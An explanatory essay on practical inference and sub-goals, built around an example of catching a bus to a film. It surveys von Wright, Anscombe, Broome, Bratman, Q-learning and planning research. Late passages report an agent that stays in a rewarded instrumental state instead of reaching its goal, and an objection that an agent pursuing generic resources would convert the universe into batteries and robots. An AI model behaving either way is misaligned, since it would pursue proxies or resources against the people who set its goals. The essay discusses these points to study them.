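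Von Wright identified the conclusion with the man's setting himself to run, after considering two other candidates. He rejected the man's insight that he has to run to be on time because that is already the second premise. Aristotle's answer, the running itself, seemed to him almost right, but if the man had a stroke and died after a hundred yards, it would be odd to say that he died before he had finished drawing the conclusion. When the action lies in the future, setting oneself to do it means deciding on it and avoiding whatever would get in the way, as Ana does if she turns down a drink at half past six.

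On this account the premises are logically conclusive. If the man sees that he must run and has a good chance of arriving in time, but makes no effort to hurry, then meeting the train is no longer an end of his action, though he might still be glad if a god carried him to the station. Von Wright admitted that this view partly shapes the concepts of wanting an end, understanding a necessity and setting oneself to act, by tying them together.

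Tying them together rules out one familiar kind of failure. Suppose Ana still intends to see the film and knows that she must leave now, but stays on the sofa. Von Wright has to say that she no longer intends to see it. He allows for weakness of will only when someone starts to act and fails to finish.

Anscombe replied to him in an essay she wrote in 1974. She argued that practical grounds may show that only one means can reach an end, but that they are just as much grounds if they show only that a certain means will reach it. As Small explains, she also distinguished what follows from a set of premises from what a person does on accepting them. Logic cannot force people to believe the consequences of what they already believe, or to take the means they think necessary.

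In *Intention*, Anscombe had agreed with Aristotle that the conclusion of practical reasoning is an action. The premises show the point of the action, but the agent's desire is not one of them. She imagined a farmer who goes to the Hereford market because it has good Jersey cows. The premise is the fact about the market, and the farmer's desire for a cow determines how the farmer acts on that fact. Someone who wanted to ruin the farm might stay away from Hereford because of the same fact. Ana's premise is likewise that the bus arrives before eight, and she acts on it because she wants to see the film.

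In 1966, Anthony Kenny tried to develop a separate logic for inferring sufficient means to a goal. His rules apply to directives, which he called fiats, and Ana's desires are directives in this sense. Just as ordinary logic should never lead from truth to falsehood, Kenny wanted rules that never lead from a plan that satisfies a person's desires to one that does not. His rules reverse the direction of ordinary inference. Catching the bus, together with the belief that catching it gets Ana to the film, entails that she sees the film. So from the directive to see the film and the same belief, she may derive the directive to catch the bus. She may derive the directive to take a taxi in the same way, so the rules do not require her to choose either.

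Anscombe rejected Kenny's logic for three reasons, which Small sets out:

- It excludes merely necessary means. Buying a ticket does not entail that Ana sees the film, so she cannot derive the directive to buy one.
- It admits arbitrary additions. Anyone who catches the bus and burns the report has caught the bus, so from the directive to catch the bus Ana could derive the directive to do both.
- It is unnecessary, because the gardener and the observer already manage with ordinary conditionals.

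Kenny later conceded that his logic related only wished-for states of affairs to one another. He wrote that it was "useful only to fairy godmothers" without a further logic of action.

Broome thinks practical reasoning ends in an intention. In his example, a person intends to go to a conference, learns that they must register in advance, and so comes to intend to register. The first intention and the belief cause the second intention, but this is not enough for reasoning, since attitudes can also cause one another without reasoning. The person must also be following a rule that distinguishes intentions from beliefs.

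Broome holds that the reasoning is correct only if the person has two beliefs. First, they must believe that they would miss the conference because they had not registered, which is stronger than believing that they will attend only if they register. Suppose they can get there only by sharing a lift with an efficient colleague, who will make sure that they register. They will then attend only if they register, but registering is a side effect of taking the lift, so they do not need to intend it. Second, they must believe that registering is up to them, which it would not be if a secretary handled it.

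This gives a useful test for sub-goals. If every route to the cinema passes a bakery, Ana will see the film only if she passes the bakery. But passing it is not one of her sub-goals, because she would lose nothing if the bakery moved.

Broome holds that rationality requires Ana to intend to catch the bus if she intends to see the film, believes that missing the bus would make her miss the film, and believes that she will miss the bus unless she forms the intention now. This requirement applies only at the last moment, when it is too late to start reasoning. At noon, she can know that she needs the bus and still reasonably put off deciding to take it. Broome therefore concludes that correct reasoning is reasoning that rationality permits rather than requires. If Ana reaches the last moment without intending to catch the bus, she can still avoid irrationality by giving up her intention to see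 the film. She cannot avoid it by concluding that the bus is unnecessary because she intends to see the film and does not intend to take a bus.

He also denies that such failures are only inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a person who shops on Fridays learns in July that the shops will be closed on the last Friday in August, and decides to shop on the Thursday that week. By early August they have forgotten this and would say, if asked, that they will shop on Friday as usual. They still intend to shop on the Thursday, and will do so, but they do not believe that they have this intention. People can therefore have an intention without the beliefs that normally come with it, so they could fail to intend a necessary means without having inconsistent beliefs.

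The accounts give different verdicts on Ana's bus, which is sufficient but has an alternative, and her ticket, which is necessary but not sufficient.

| Account | Conclusion | Catching the bus | Buying a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Wright | Setting herself to act | Outside his syllogism | Compelled, unless she gives up the film |
| Anscombe | An action | Well grounded, as is the taxi | Well grounded, and required for the film |
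| Kenny | A directive | Permitted, as is the taxi | Cannot be derived |
| Broome | An intention | Permitted if she would otherwise miss the film | Permitted, and required once she can wait no longer |

Anscombe's account fits the schema best, because it covers both kinds of means and explains why a person may choose between two sufficient ones. It is less helpful for explaining a sub-goal that Ana holds for hours before acting on it. In that case, the conclusion of her inference has to be something like Broome's intention, a directive representation that can exist before any movement.

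### How a second goal can block the inference

Philosophers call practical inference defeasible because further information can undermine it without showing that any of the original premises were false. A valid deduction, by contrast, remains valid no matter what premises we add.

Suppose Ana has also promised to phone a colleague at a quarter past seven, from somewhere quiet. She still wants to see the film, and the seven o'clock bus would still get her there in time. But the bus is noisy, and she would be on it when she had to make the call. A taxi at half past seven would let her do both, so she should no longer conclude that she should catch the bus.

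Anscombe's own example concerns a man who knows that vitamin X is good for men over 60, that pigs' tripes are full of it, and that he is over 60. He sees some tripes in front of him and takes some. According to Small, several considerations could have stopped him. He might be a vegetarian or already full, the tripes might be bad for his cholesterol, or they might belong to another diner. In each case, it would still be true that the tripes contain vitamin X and that he wants to be healthy.

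One could try to make the inference secure by adding a premise that nothing excludes taking the means. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* mentions such a clause. To know that it is true, Ana would have to check whether taking the bus conflicts with anything else she wants, so the inference would no longer depend on a single goal and a single belief.

The inference can also fail when the means is necessary. Buying a ticket may be the only way for Ana to see the film, but if she needs the money for her rent, she may do better to give up the film. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) treats such inferences as steps towards adopting a plan, and compares them to inferring an explanation from evidence. A good plan achieves at least some of the important things the agent wants and rules out as few of the others as possible. The inference is defeasible because even a rational plan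 may leave some desires unsatisfied. If no plan serves both of Ana's goals, she still has to rank them.

Sometimes a means defeats the goal it was inferred from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a man who needs a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is necessary for the display, and baking a giant loaf is sufficient for baking a loaf, but the giant loaf would leave no flour for the cake. Each step looks correct by itself, and the man goes wrong only because he stops checking his sub-goal against the original goal.

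### Whether having an end gives a reason for the means

So far Ana's goal has been harmless, but the schema applies to any goal. This raises the question of whether intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means, apart from whatever is good about the end.

If intending an end gave people a reason to take the means, reasons would be too easy to come by. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (2011) describes a glass of petrol that nobody has any reason to drink. Someone who formed the bizarre intention of filling their stomach with any liquid at all would then have a reason to drink it. White's *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* describes someone who decides to turn the square tiles in a bathroom by 90 degrees, which would leave the floor looking exactly as before. If that decision created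 reasons to tear up the tiles, turn them and fix them down again, it would create reasons for every step of a pointless project.

But if intending an end gives no such reason, it is hard to say what is wrong with the woman in Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005). She has resolved to buy a car and knows that she cannot buy it without making an offer, but she does not intend ever to make one. She seems irrational whether or not the car is worth buying.

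Broome and the philosopher Jay Wallace proposed a solution that depends on where "reason" goes in the principle. On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend the end, you have a reason to take the means. On the wide-scope reading, you have a reason to make this whole conditional true: *if you intend the end, you take the means*. The woman can satisfy the wide-scope principle by making an offer or by giving up the car. The petrol drinker can satisfy it by dropping his intention, so the principle doesn't imply that he has a reason to drink.

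Rippon uses a parallel argument to show why the narrow reading does not follow from the wide one. It is necessarily true that if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. The cat is in fact on the mat, but it does not follow that something is necessarily on the mat, because the cat could have been elsewhere.

Raz thinks the problem returns. He argues that a reason to do one of two things is a reason to do each of them, though not both. Schroeder's *Instrumental Mythology* (2005) illustrates this with two brands of milk. If you have a reason to buy milk, you plausibly have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, even though it does not follow that you ought to buy brand A if you ought to buy milk. In the same way, a reason either to abandon a murder or to buy the poison would also be a reason to buy the poison.

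The dispute is therefore about whether a reason to achieve something gives a person a reason to take every action that would achieve it. Broome offered a counterexample in which a person could stop feeling hungry this afternoon by eating a sandwich or by killing himself. On Raz's view, the person's reason to relieve his hunger gives him a reason to do either. Broome finds this implication obviously false, but Raz accepts it. Rippon sides with Broome and argues that Raz has misunderstood what it means to have a reason to do one thing or another.

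In Raz's own view, reasons for means come from the value of what they help to achieve, whether or not anyone has adopted it as an end. A mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old. The woman who will never make an offer has a malfunction in her ability to respond to what she herself takes to be reasons; she is not ignoring a special reason created by her end. Raz concludes that "there is no such thing as instrumental rationality", meaning that it is not a distinct kind of rationality with reasons of its own.

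Schroeder replies that if there is any reason to function properly, and taking the means to one's ends is one way of doing so, then by Raz's own principle people do have a reason to take those means. Schroeder would rather accept that ends give reasons, and he explains why this sounds wrong in the strange cases. He claims that you have a reason to eat your car, which is that it contains iron. This seems false at first, and a little less so once he adds that the reason is about as poor as reasons get. The petrol drinker's reason could likewise be real but far too weak to mention.

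White argues that people decide whether to adopt an end partly by asking whether they have good enough reasons to do what it would require. If adopting the end strengthened those reasons, the decision would help to justify itself. This objection does not rest on intuitions about strange cases, and it seems to me the most serious problem for Schroeder's proposal because it applies however weak the added reason is.

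White also objects to views on which only the value of the end matters. Ana has good reasons both to see the film and to write the report. If she has decided to stay in and write, walking to the bus stop would be pointless, even though it is still a necessary step towards something worth doing. White's solution is that Ana has a reason to catch the bus for the sake of seeing the film, rather than a reason simply to catch the bus, and she can act on it only as part of going to see the film.

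These disputes are about what justifies the step, but an agent can take the step without justification. For example, the petrol drinker can still work out that he has to pick up the glass.

### Working backwards from the goal

Ana's bus is still some distance from anything she can do in her living room. To get from the film to a movement she can make now, she has to repeat the inference, treating each new sub-goal as the starting point for the next. Computer scientists call this backward chaining. In Ana's case it takes three steps:

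1. She wants to see the film and believes that she will see it if she is at the cinema by eight. Being there by eight becomes a sub-goal.
2. She believes that she will be there by eight if she catches the seven o'clock bus. Catching the bus becomes a sub-goal.
3. She believes that she will catch the bus if she leaves home at ten to seven. Leaving is something she can do straight away, so the search stops and she puts on her coat.

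She then carries out the steps in the opposite order, leaving first, then catching the bus and arriving. She can use the same three beliefs forwards, with modus ponens, to predict where she will be at each stage.

A search like this can branch or fail. If the bus is cancelled, Ana goes back to the second step and looks for another belief about what would get her to the cinema, such as one about taxis. If she also needs a ticket, a separate chain has to end in buying one. A procedure that stopped at the first chain it found would put her on the seven o'clock bus even if she had promised to make a phone call, and it would also select baking the giant loaf as a sub-goal. To avoid such mistakes, the procedure has to check each proposed sub-goal against the original goal and the agent's other goals.

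The chain shows how Ana's goals depend on one another, but her thoughts don't have to come in that order. She might see the bus approaching and only then remember the film. Anscombe thought it would be absurd to read Aristotle's syllogisms as a record of mental processes, since people rarely go through all the steps. She took them to describe an order that is present whenever someone acts with an intention. A man who moves a pump handle to fill a cistern can say why he is moving his arm, even if he never went over the reason in his head.

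### Telling inference from habit

If Ana does not have to go through the steps of the inference consciously, an observer cannot tell from one trip whether her goal and belief caused it. She may have caught the seven o'clock bus every Friday for years, so that the time of day alone prompts her to leave.

One way to test whether someone is acting for a goal or from habit is to remove the goal and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose Ana learns that tonight's film is one she has already seen and hated. She will stay at home if she goes to the bus stop only to get to the film, but she may go anyway if she goes from habit. Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation.

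The test does not require asking for reasons, so it also suits animals. An experimenter could train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make that food unappealing. If the rat's pressing depends on the food's current value to it and on a link between pressing and food, the rat should press less when it returns to the lever. If it presses from habit, it should press about as much as before.

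The lever must deliver nothing during the test. Otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, which could weaken even a habit. A second group of rats should have a different food made unappealing, to rule out that the treatment simply makes rats less active or less hungry.

An experimenter can also change the belief and leave the goal alone. If Ana hears that the seven o'clock bus no longer stops at the cinema, she should take a taxi if she is choosing her transport by inference, but would still take that bus if she is acting from habit.

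Von Wright thought it plausible that only creatures with a language could grasp that an act is needed for an end. A rat that passed both tests would be evidence against him, unless he could explain its behaviour without assuming it grasps what the lever does. A rat's failure would be less informative, since an animal capable of inference may still act from habit after pressing the same lever many times.

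## How ranking and practical inference differ and how they interact

Ana first ranked the film above the report, which left her pursuing one of two goals she already had. She then inferred a new goal, taking the bus, from her goal of seeing the film.

| | Ranking | Practical inference |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Two or more goals, each with a strength and a success likelihood | One goal and a conditional belief |
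| Produces | A selection among existing goals | A new goal |
| Effect on the original goals | The losers wait or are dropped | The original goal stays in force |
| Uses from each goal | Its strength and odds | The outcome it aims at |
| Typical mistake | Pursuing the less valuable goal | Adopting a means that would not work |

People who build AI agents make a similar distinction. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) split practical reasoning into deliberation, which is deciding what to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to achieve it. Deliberation produces intentions, and means-ends reasoning produces plans.

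### What each operation needs from a goal's content

Suppose someone wrote each of Ana's goals on a card and sealed it in an envelope marked only with the goal's strength and odds. Ana could still multiply the numbers and pick the envelope that scores 5.4, but she could not start planning her evening until she opened it and read the goal.

The content of her goals does matter earlier, when she estimates her odds. She gets the figure of 0.9 from what she knows about buses and cinemas. Once she has the numbers, she can rank the goals without considering their content.

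In practical inference, the goal has to match the outcome named in the conditional belief. Suppose Ana wants to see the film her sister recommended, and she believes the seven o'clock bus would get her to the film at the Odeon. If she does not realise that these are the same film, she will not infer that she should catch the bus. Wanting to see the film more strongly would not help, because she lacks a belief that connects the two descriptions.

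An agent could therefore have either ability without the other. An animal that compares its hunger with its thirst and then follows a fixed routine for feeding or drinking ranks goals without inferring any. An agent with only one goal would have nothing to rank, but it could still infer a long series of sub-goals.

### How a cancelled bus reverses the ranking

At half past six, the bus company cancels the seven o'clock bus. There are no taxis free tonight, and Ana thinks that if she walks she has a 0.5 chance of arriving in time. Her scores are now:

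- film: 6 × 0.5 = 3.0
- report: 10 × 0.4 = 4.0

She should stay in and write, even though she wants the film and the report just as much as she did before. Only her belief about how to get to the cinema has changed. Going to the film would still be the better choice only if walking gave her a better than 0.67 chance of seeing it (4.0 ÷ 6 is about 0.67).

A goal's success likelihood thus depends on the best means the agent has found. If Ana had never thought of the bus and had assumed she would have to walk, she would have ranked the report first even with the bus running. She needs some idea of the means before she can rank her goals, but working out a detailed plan for every goal would waste effort on the ones she then puts aside. One solution is to rank the goals using rough odds from memory, plan in detail only for the top-ranked goal, and rank again if the plan turns out much worse than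 she expected.

### How much strength a sub-goal inherits

Ana's goal of catching the bus needs some strength of its own, because it competes with other things she could do at ten to seven, such as finishing her tea. That strength comes from the film, and it depends on how much worse she would do without the bus. If she has another way of getting to the film, the bus should score less than the film's full 5.4.

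If Ana would otherwise walk, the bus raises her chance of seeing the film from 0.5 to 0.9:

6 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 2.4

However, without the bus she would do better to write the report, which scores 4.0, than to walk. Compared with that alternative, the bus is worth less:

5.4 − 4.0 = 1.4

The right figure is 2.4 if Ana has settled on the film and is only choosing how to travel, and 1.4 if she might still write the report instead. The difference matters when the bus has a drawback. Suppose she dreads a crowded bus enough to subtract 2 from her evening. The bus is still better than walking, because 2.4 is more than 2, but the film would now score 3.4, which is less than the report's 4.0. She should therefore write the report, even though the bus is still the better way to get to the film.

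An equally good alternative reduces the inherited strength to zero. If a taxi were available with the same odds and at no extra cost, Ana would be no worse off if she lost only the bus or only the taxi. Losing both would leave her worse off by 1.4, so the strength belongs to the broader sub-goal of getting to the cinema by eight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a medical case with the same structure. A doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve the patient's pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. Giving the second drug would help cause the relief, but the patient would get the same relief without it, so the doctor has nothing to gain by giving it, however cheap it is. A rule that favoured every cause of a wanted outcome would wrongly favour giving the second drug. Comparing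 the outcome with and without the drug avoids this mistake.

A necessary means can also inherit very little strength from its end. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, a journal has asked Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He cannot write the review without accepting the commission, but he is very unlikely to write it even if he accepts. Professor Dispatch is in the same position but would very probably write it if he accepted. If the review has a strength of 10 for both, and their chances of finishing it are 0.1 and 0.9, then accepting has a strength of 1 for Procrastinate and 9 for Dispatch.

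Procrastinate needs a realistic estimate of his own behaviour to predict what accepting would achieve. This is true even if his chance is low only because of what he himself will do, and even if, as the philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter argues, he ought both to accept and to write the review.

### Counting the same value twice

Ana should not add the strength of the bus to the film's score of 5.4. The bus has value for her only because it improves her chance of seeing the film, and the film's score already includes that improvement.

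The error grows with the number of steps in a plan. Suppose Ana must leave home, catch the bus and arrive by eight to see the film, and each of these sub-goals inherits the film's full score of 5.4. Adding all three to the film's own score would give 21.6. She would then go out even if the report had a strength of 50, because its score would be only 50 × 0.4 = 20. She could raise the total further by describing the walk to the bus stop as two sub-goals.

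Adding is correct when one means serves two separate final goals. If the bus also passes a library where Ana wants to return a book, she can add together its contributions to returning the book and seeing the film.

In some environments, an agent that values a sub-goal for its own sake will never reach the final goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* for a simple artificial agent that moves among three states and tries to maximize its reward per step. The agent starts in the "common" state, which gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. It then passes through an "instrumental" state, which gives a reward of −1, and reaches a "terminal" state, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. It can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely, receiving −1 at each step.

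Suppose that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, that the terminal state gives a reward of 20, and that the instrumental state gives −1. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose a designer then changes the instrumental state's reward to 1 because that state leads to the terminal one. The agent will now stay in the instrumental state, since staying earns 1 per step and a full round earns only 21 ÷ 102, or about 0.21. By the original measure it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. Even a reward of 0.2 for the instrumental state, a hundredth of the terminal state's reward, would be enough to make the agent stay.

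The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily keep returning to a state that merely leads to them. Double counting would distort Ana's ranking but would not leave her riding the bus all night, because she cannot collect the value of catching the bus repeatedly. The mistake is easy to make when training an AI system, though, because designers often deliberately reward intermediate steps to speed up learning.

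### When a sub-goal should lapse

A sub-goal can lose all its inherited strength in several ways. If a friend brings the film round at five and Ana watches it then, catching the bus no longer affects whether she sees it. If she learns that the seven o'clock bus now goes somewhere else, catching it no longer changes her chance of seeing the film. In both cases she should drop the sub-goal of catching the bus. Her desire to see the film, however, does not depend on what she believes about buses.

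Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an example in which someone drops a chain of sub-goals all at once. The person wants chocolate and plans to drive to the supermarket, so they need to get into the car, and for that they need the keys. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. They no longer have any reason to drive to the supermarket or carry the keys, but they still want chocolate, so they order a chocolate pizza.

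Whether a sub-goal lapses automatically depends on what a sub-goal is. In his part of Smith and Harcourt's *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004), Michael Smith treats instrumental rationality as coherence between a person's non-instrumental desires and their beliefs about means, with no special connection to reasoning. He and several other philosophers deny that an instrumental desire is a separate state of mind. On their view, Ana's desire to catch the bus is just her desire to see the film and her belief about the bus, related in the right way, so it should disappear as soon as she gives up that belief.

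People seem to store sub-goals separately from the goals they serve. A shopper, for example, can remember that they need milk without remembering what they wanted it for. A stored sub-goal can also become out of date. Suppose Ana plans to catch the bus on Friday. On Tuesday she hears that it no longer runs on Fridays, but she does not connect this with her plan. If someone asked about her plans, she would still say that she was catching the bus on Friday, even though she would say that it doesn't run on Fridays if asked about the bus.

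Ana would drop the plan to catch the bus as soon as she noticed the conflict, which is not how people treat something they want for its own sake. This is a reason to doubt that catching the bus has become a final goal, as a defender of Smith's view could say. It makes more sense to think of sub-goals as separate states that people have to update, and sometimes forget to.

### How intentions limit re-ranking

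If Ana recalculated her scores every time something changed, she would have little time left to act on them. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions prevent this constant recalculation. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns his theory into a design for an artificial agent that cannot compute instantly, so the world may change while it is still deciding what to do.

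On this view, Ana's decision to see the film gives her the problem of how to get there and rules out options that conflict with it. In their design, a "compatibility filter" removes any option inconsistent with the agent's existing plans and beliefs, and the agent weighs only those that remain. If one friend proposes dinner at half past seven, Ana can decline without comparing dinner with the film. If another offers her a lift to the cinema, she can compare the lift with the bus. In Bratman's later summary, *Rational Planning Agency*, prior plans settle practical questions about the future, and so they "pose problems of means" and filter the solutions.

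Plans can leave details open, and the filter should exclude only options that conflict with the parts already settled. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who plans to buy a book. Spending all their cash at lunch would be inconsistent with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan simply to buy it, since they could use a credit card.

An agent that never reconsidered would do badly when circumstances changed, so the design also includes a "filter override", which makes the agent compare an excluded option with its current plan when certain events occur. If Ana's manager phones to say that her promotion depends on the report, she should reconsider, although she may still decide to go out. An override that reacts to every surprise saves no thinking, but if it reacts to too little, the agent will ignore some options that it would have chosen if it had compared them.

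When the bus is cancelled, this design can lead to a different choice than constant re-ranking would. When a means fails, the agent normally looks for another means to the same end. Ana would find that she could walk, and if nothing triggered the override, she would set out with a 0.5 chance of seeing the film. Going to the film would then score 3.0, while staying at home would score 4.0. The lower score may still be worth accepting because the policy saves her a lot of thinking on other evenings.

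Much then depends on when the agent reconsiders, which the 1988 design left largely open. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that checking whether to reconsider must take less computation than deliberating, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. The check must also be imperfect, because one that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option incompatible with its current intention is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation.

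Ana might use the strength of her goals as this easily checked signal. If the manager's call raised the strength of the report goal from 10 to 25, she would notice, and the new score of 10.0 would justify staying in. But the cancelled bus changes neither goal's strength, so she would miss it unless she also watched for large drops in her odds. With only two goals, she could easily redo the calculation, and Cariani accepts that a filter may be redundant when deliberation is that simple. He thinks it matters more for open-ended activities such as conversation or creative work.

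### Whether expected utility makes inference redundant

Expected utility theory seems to let an agent do without practical inference. The agent could list every complete course of action open to it, calculate the expected utility of each, and choose the one with the highest. One item on Ana's list would be "leave at ten to seven, catch the bus, see the film". She could choose that item without making it a goal to catch the bus.

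In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes such a system and accepts that sub-goals disappear from it, because actions lead straight to outcomes and only outcomes have utility. Sub-goals return once the system represents the events between action and outcome. If reaching the cinema leads to the film regardless of how one gets there, a planner can work backwards from the film, as Ana did. Yudkowsky treats this purely as a shortcut for computing plans, to be abandoned wherever the regularity fails. For example, a driver who needs to get into a car would not rip off the door with a steam shovel, because that would defeat the purpose of getting in.

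Bratman and colleagues observe, however, that decision theory takes the competing alternatives as given, and that specifying them first requires a finished means-end analysis. Ana can use a 0.9 chance of seeing the film in her calculation because she has already worked out that there is a bus.

She could avoid this by listing every possible sequence of actions, but the list would quickly become unmanageable. With 10 actions available at each of 6 steps, there are a million sequences. If she knew two sub-goals that divided the route into three two-step stretches, she could search 100 sequences for each stretch, or 300 in total. This reduction depends on having good sub-goals to begin with.

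In *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020) measured how a sub-goal affects search in a small grid. Breadth-first search, which examines locations in order of their distance from the start, visited 49 locations before it found the goal. With one well-placed sub-goal, it visited 26. For A\* search, which favours locations that seem closer to the goal, the number fell from 28 to 13.

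Sub-goals do not always help. In one of the networks that the 2020 paper analysed, no set of sub-goals made breadth-first search more efficient. The team's later paper, *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022), also tested a random walk, which moves between neighbouring locations at random until it reaches its target. A sub-goal made this search less efficient, because a random walk will often reach the final target without passing through the sub-goal.

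The 2022 paper also tested whether people choose sub-goals that reduce the computation needed for planning. In an experiment with 806 participants and 30 networks, people's responses fitted this account better than the two rival theories of how an ideal planner would divide up a task. The best fit was a simple heuristic that favours locations on many of the shortest routes, and the theory helps to explain why that heuristic works. The earlier paper found a less favourable case. An older experiment had asked people where to put a bus stop in the network where sub-goals saved no search, and they still overwhelmingly picked the locations that connected its two halves. Correa and colleagues suggest that placing a bus stop may involve a different process from planning a route.

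These results show that a sub-goal can be useful because it makes planning easier, even when it does not shorten the route. In one of the team's examples, someone going from work to the post office first heads for a familiar café because they know the way from there. An expected-utility calculation that ignores the effort of planning would leave out this benefit. The results concern sub-goals as places to pass through, so they do not show that people reason with explicit conditional beliefs.

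John Pollock goes further in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, arguing that a realistic agent cannot aim to find the best possible plan and should not simply compare plans by their expected values. Limits on search don't require such a radical conclusion, because an agent can judge options by expected utility while relying on inference to find a manageable number of them. Inference is redundant only for an agent with unlimited time and computation to search all its options.

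### Learned values without sub-goals

An agent can also avoid the search by learning from experience which actions tend to work out well. In Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, the agent stores a number for each action in each situation. After every action, it updates that number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action taken, and *r* is the reward that followed. The new situation is *s′*, and the maximum is the highest stored value among the actions *a′* available there. The learning rate α sets how much the stored value changes at each update, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

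Suppose that a learner repeatedly makes Ana's trip. It leaves home, boards the bus and enters the cinema, and only entering the cinema brings a reward, of 6. All the stored values start at zero, α is 0.5, and γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. The first three trips produce these values:

| After trip | Leaving home | Boarding the bus | Entering the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
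| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 5.25 |

With more trips, all three values approach 6. Leaving home gains value even though the learner never receives a reward for it. If the trip succeeded only nine times in ten and the learning rate were low, the values would settle near 5.4. The learner would then prefer leaving home to writing a report worth 4.0, as Ana does.

But the learner stores only a number for boarding the bus. It has no belief that boarding leads to the film, and it doesn't represent the film as the outcome to achieve, so it has no sub-goal of catching the bus. It can rank actions but cannot make practical inferences.

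The difference shows when circumstances change. The learner's value of 5.4 combines the strength of the goal with its likelihood, and the learner does not store the 6 and the 0.9 separately. If Ana hears that her chance has fallen to 0.5, she can work out the new score of 3.0 before she leaves the house. The learner has to make more trips to update its value. Suppose all its values have reached 6 and the cinema then closes for good, so the reward falls to zero. On the first wasted trip, only the value of entering the cinema falls. The value of boarding falls on the second trip, and the value of leaving home does not start to fall until the third. Outcome devaluation tests detect this kind of persistence.

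Q-learning therefore shows that an agent can take a series of useful steps without inferring any of them, but that doesn't mean Ana plans without inference, because she can change her plans after hearing a single announcement. An agent can also combine the two, using stored values on familiar evenings and working out the consequences when something unexpected happens. Yudkowsky similarly says that people must sometimes discard a cached value and calculate the actual expected utility when planning.

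### Whether sub-goals are more accommodating than final goals

Because a sub-goal gets its value from another goal, an agent should pursue it without damaging that goal. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, think this could help in designing safe AI. They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who does not care whether the oven melts once the cake is done. But if this person goes out for cocoa powder before baking, they will avoid breaking the eggs or ruining the oven, since they still need both.

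In a second example, a chef cares only about a restaurant's long-term success, and baking a cake for a customer is one of many sub-goals. The chef does not know what later customers will order, so it makes sense to leave ingredients and counter space available. Other chefs need to know where the leftover eggs are, so the chef also has reason to behave predictably and keep them informed. Wentworth and Lorell compare this behavior with corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to cooperate with people's attempts to correct it.

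Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an AI system needs a final goal at all. In the restaurant, money and clean plates are useful for many purposes. Someone who avoided interfering with other people's access to such things would rarely get in their way, whatever they ultimately wanted. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an agent that respects constraints like this throughout the world and has no final goal.

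Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, objected that the chefs in the example are all working towards the same end. Two agents who know they share an end would want to coordinate anyway, so the example does not show that sub-goals are cooperative towards outsiders. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms also predicted that an agent pursuing only generally useful things would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots.

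One author replied that the proposal concerns the constraints on sub-goals. They hope to find that roughly the same constraints apply to many sub-goals of many final goals, so that an agent could respect them without knowing which final goal it was serving. Such an agent would build batteries and robots only in ways that left other plans intact. The author described this as a rough mental picture that still lacked a formal definition. Another commenter suggested that a planner could instead give resources internal prices, so that using up the eggs would count as a cost to every other plan that might need them.

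The arithmetic of inherited strength supports the claim about sub-goals of the same final goal. If Ana could catch the bus only by spending her ticket money on the fare, catching it would no longer improve her chance of seeing the film, so the goal of catching it would inherit no strength. The claim about agents without final goals is much less well supported. Ana avoids spending the ticket money because she wants to see the film, and it is unclear what would make an agent with no final goal keep to such constraints.

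The cake example also exaggerates the contrast, because the baker has only one final goal. Ana has two, so she would not delete her half-finished report to get out of the house sooner. An agent may therefore pursue a final goal carefully because it has other goals that also matter.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that final goals and sub-goals are sharply distinct. He compares human values to genes. In his view, a plant's genes for chlorophyll have no special status. They came first, and so many later genes depend on them that evolution can hardly replace them. One could still call them "terminal" and treat the plant's other genes as means of passing them on, and this would predict fairly well how the other genes evolve. Ngo thinks that people likewise start with some early values and develop strategies for achieving them, which then become values with strategies of their own. He would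 describe goals by how much power they have over other goals and how easily an agent could replace them.

Critics of the analogy have replied that the two kinds of goal still differ in how they depend on beliefs. A person who eats spinach only because they think it is healthy may stop if they change their mind, whereas someone who loves chocolate needs no such belief. Many people also work for years in jobs they never come to enjoy for their own sake, so sub-goals do not always become goals in their own right. Ngo's view does fit cases in which they do, as when someone takes up ballet to impress another person and later dances for its own sake.

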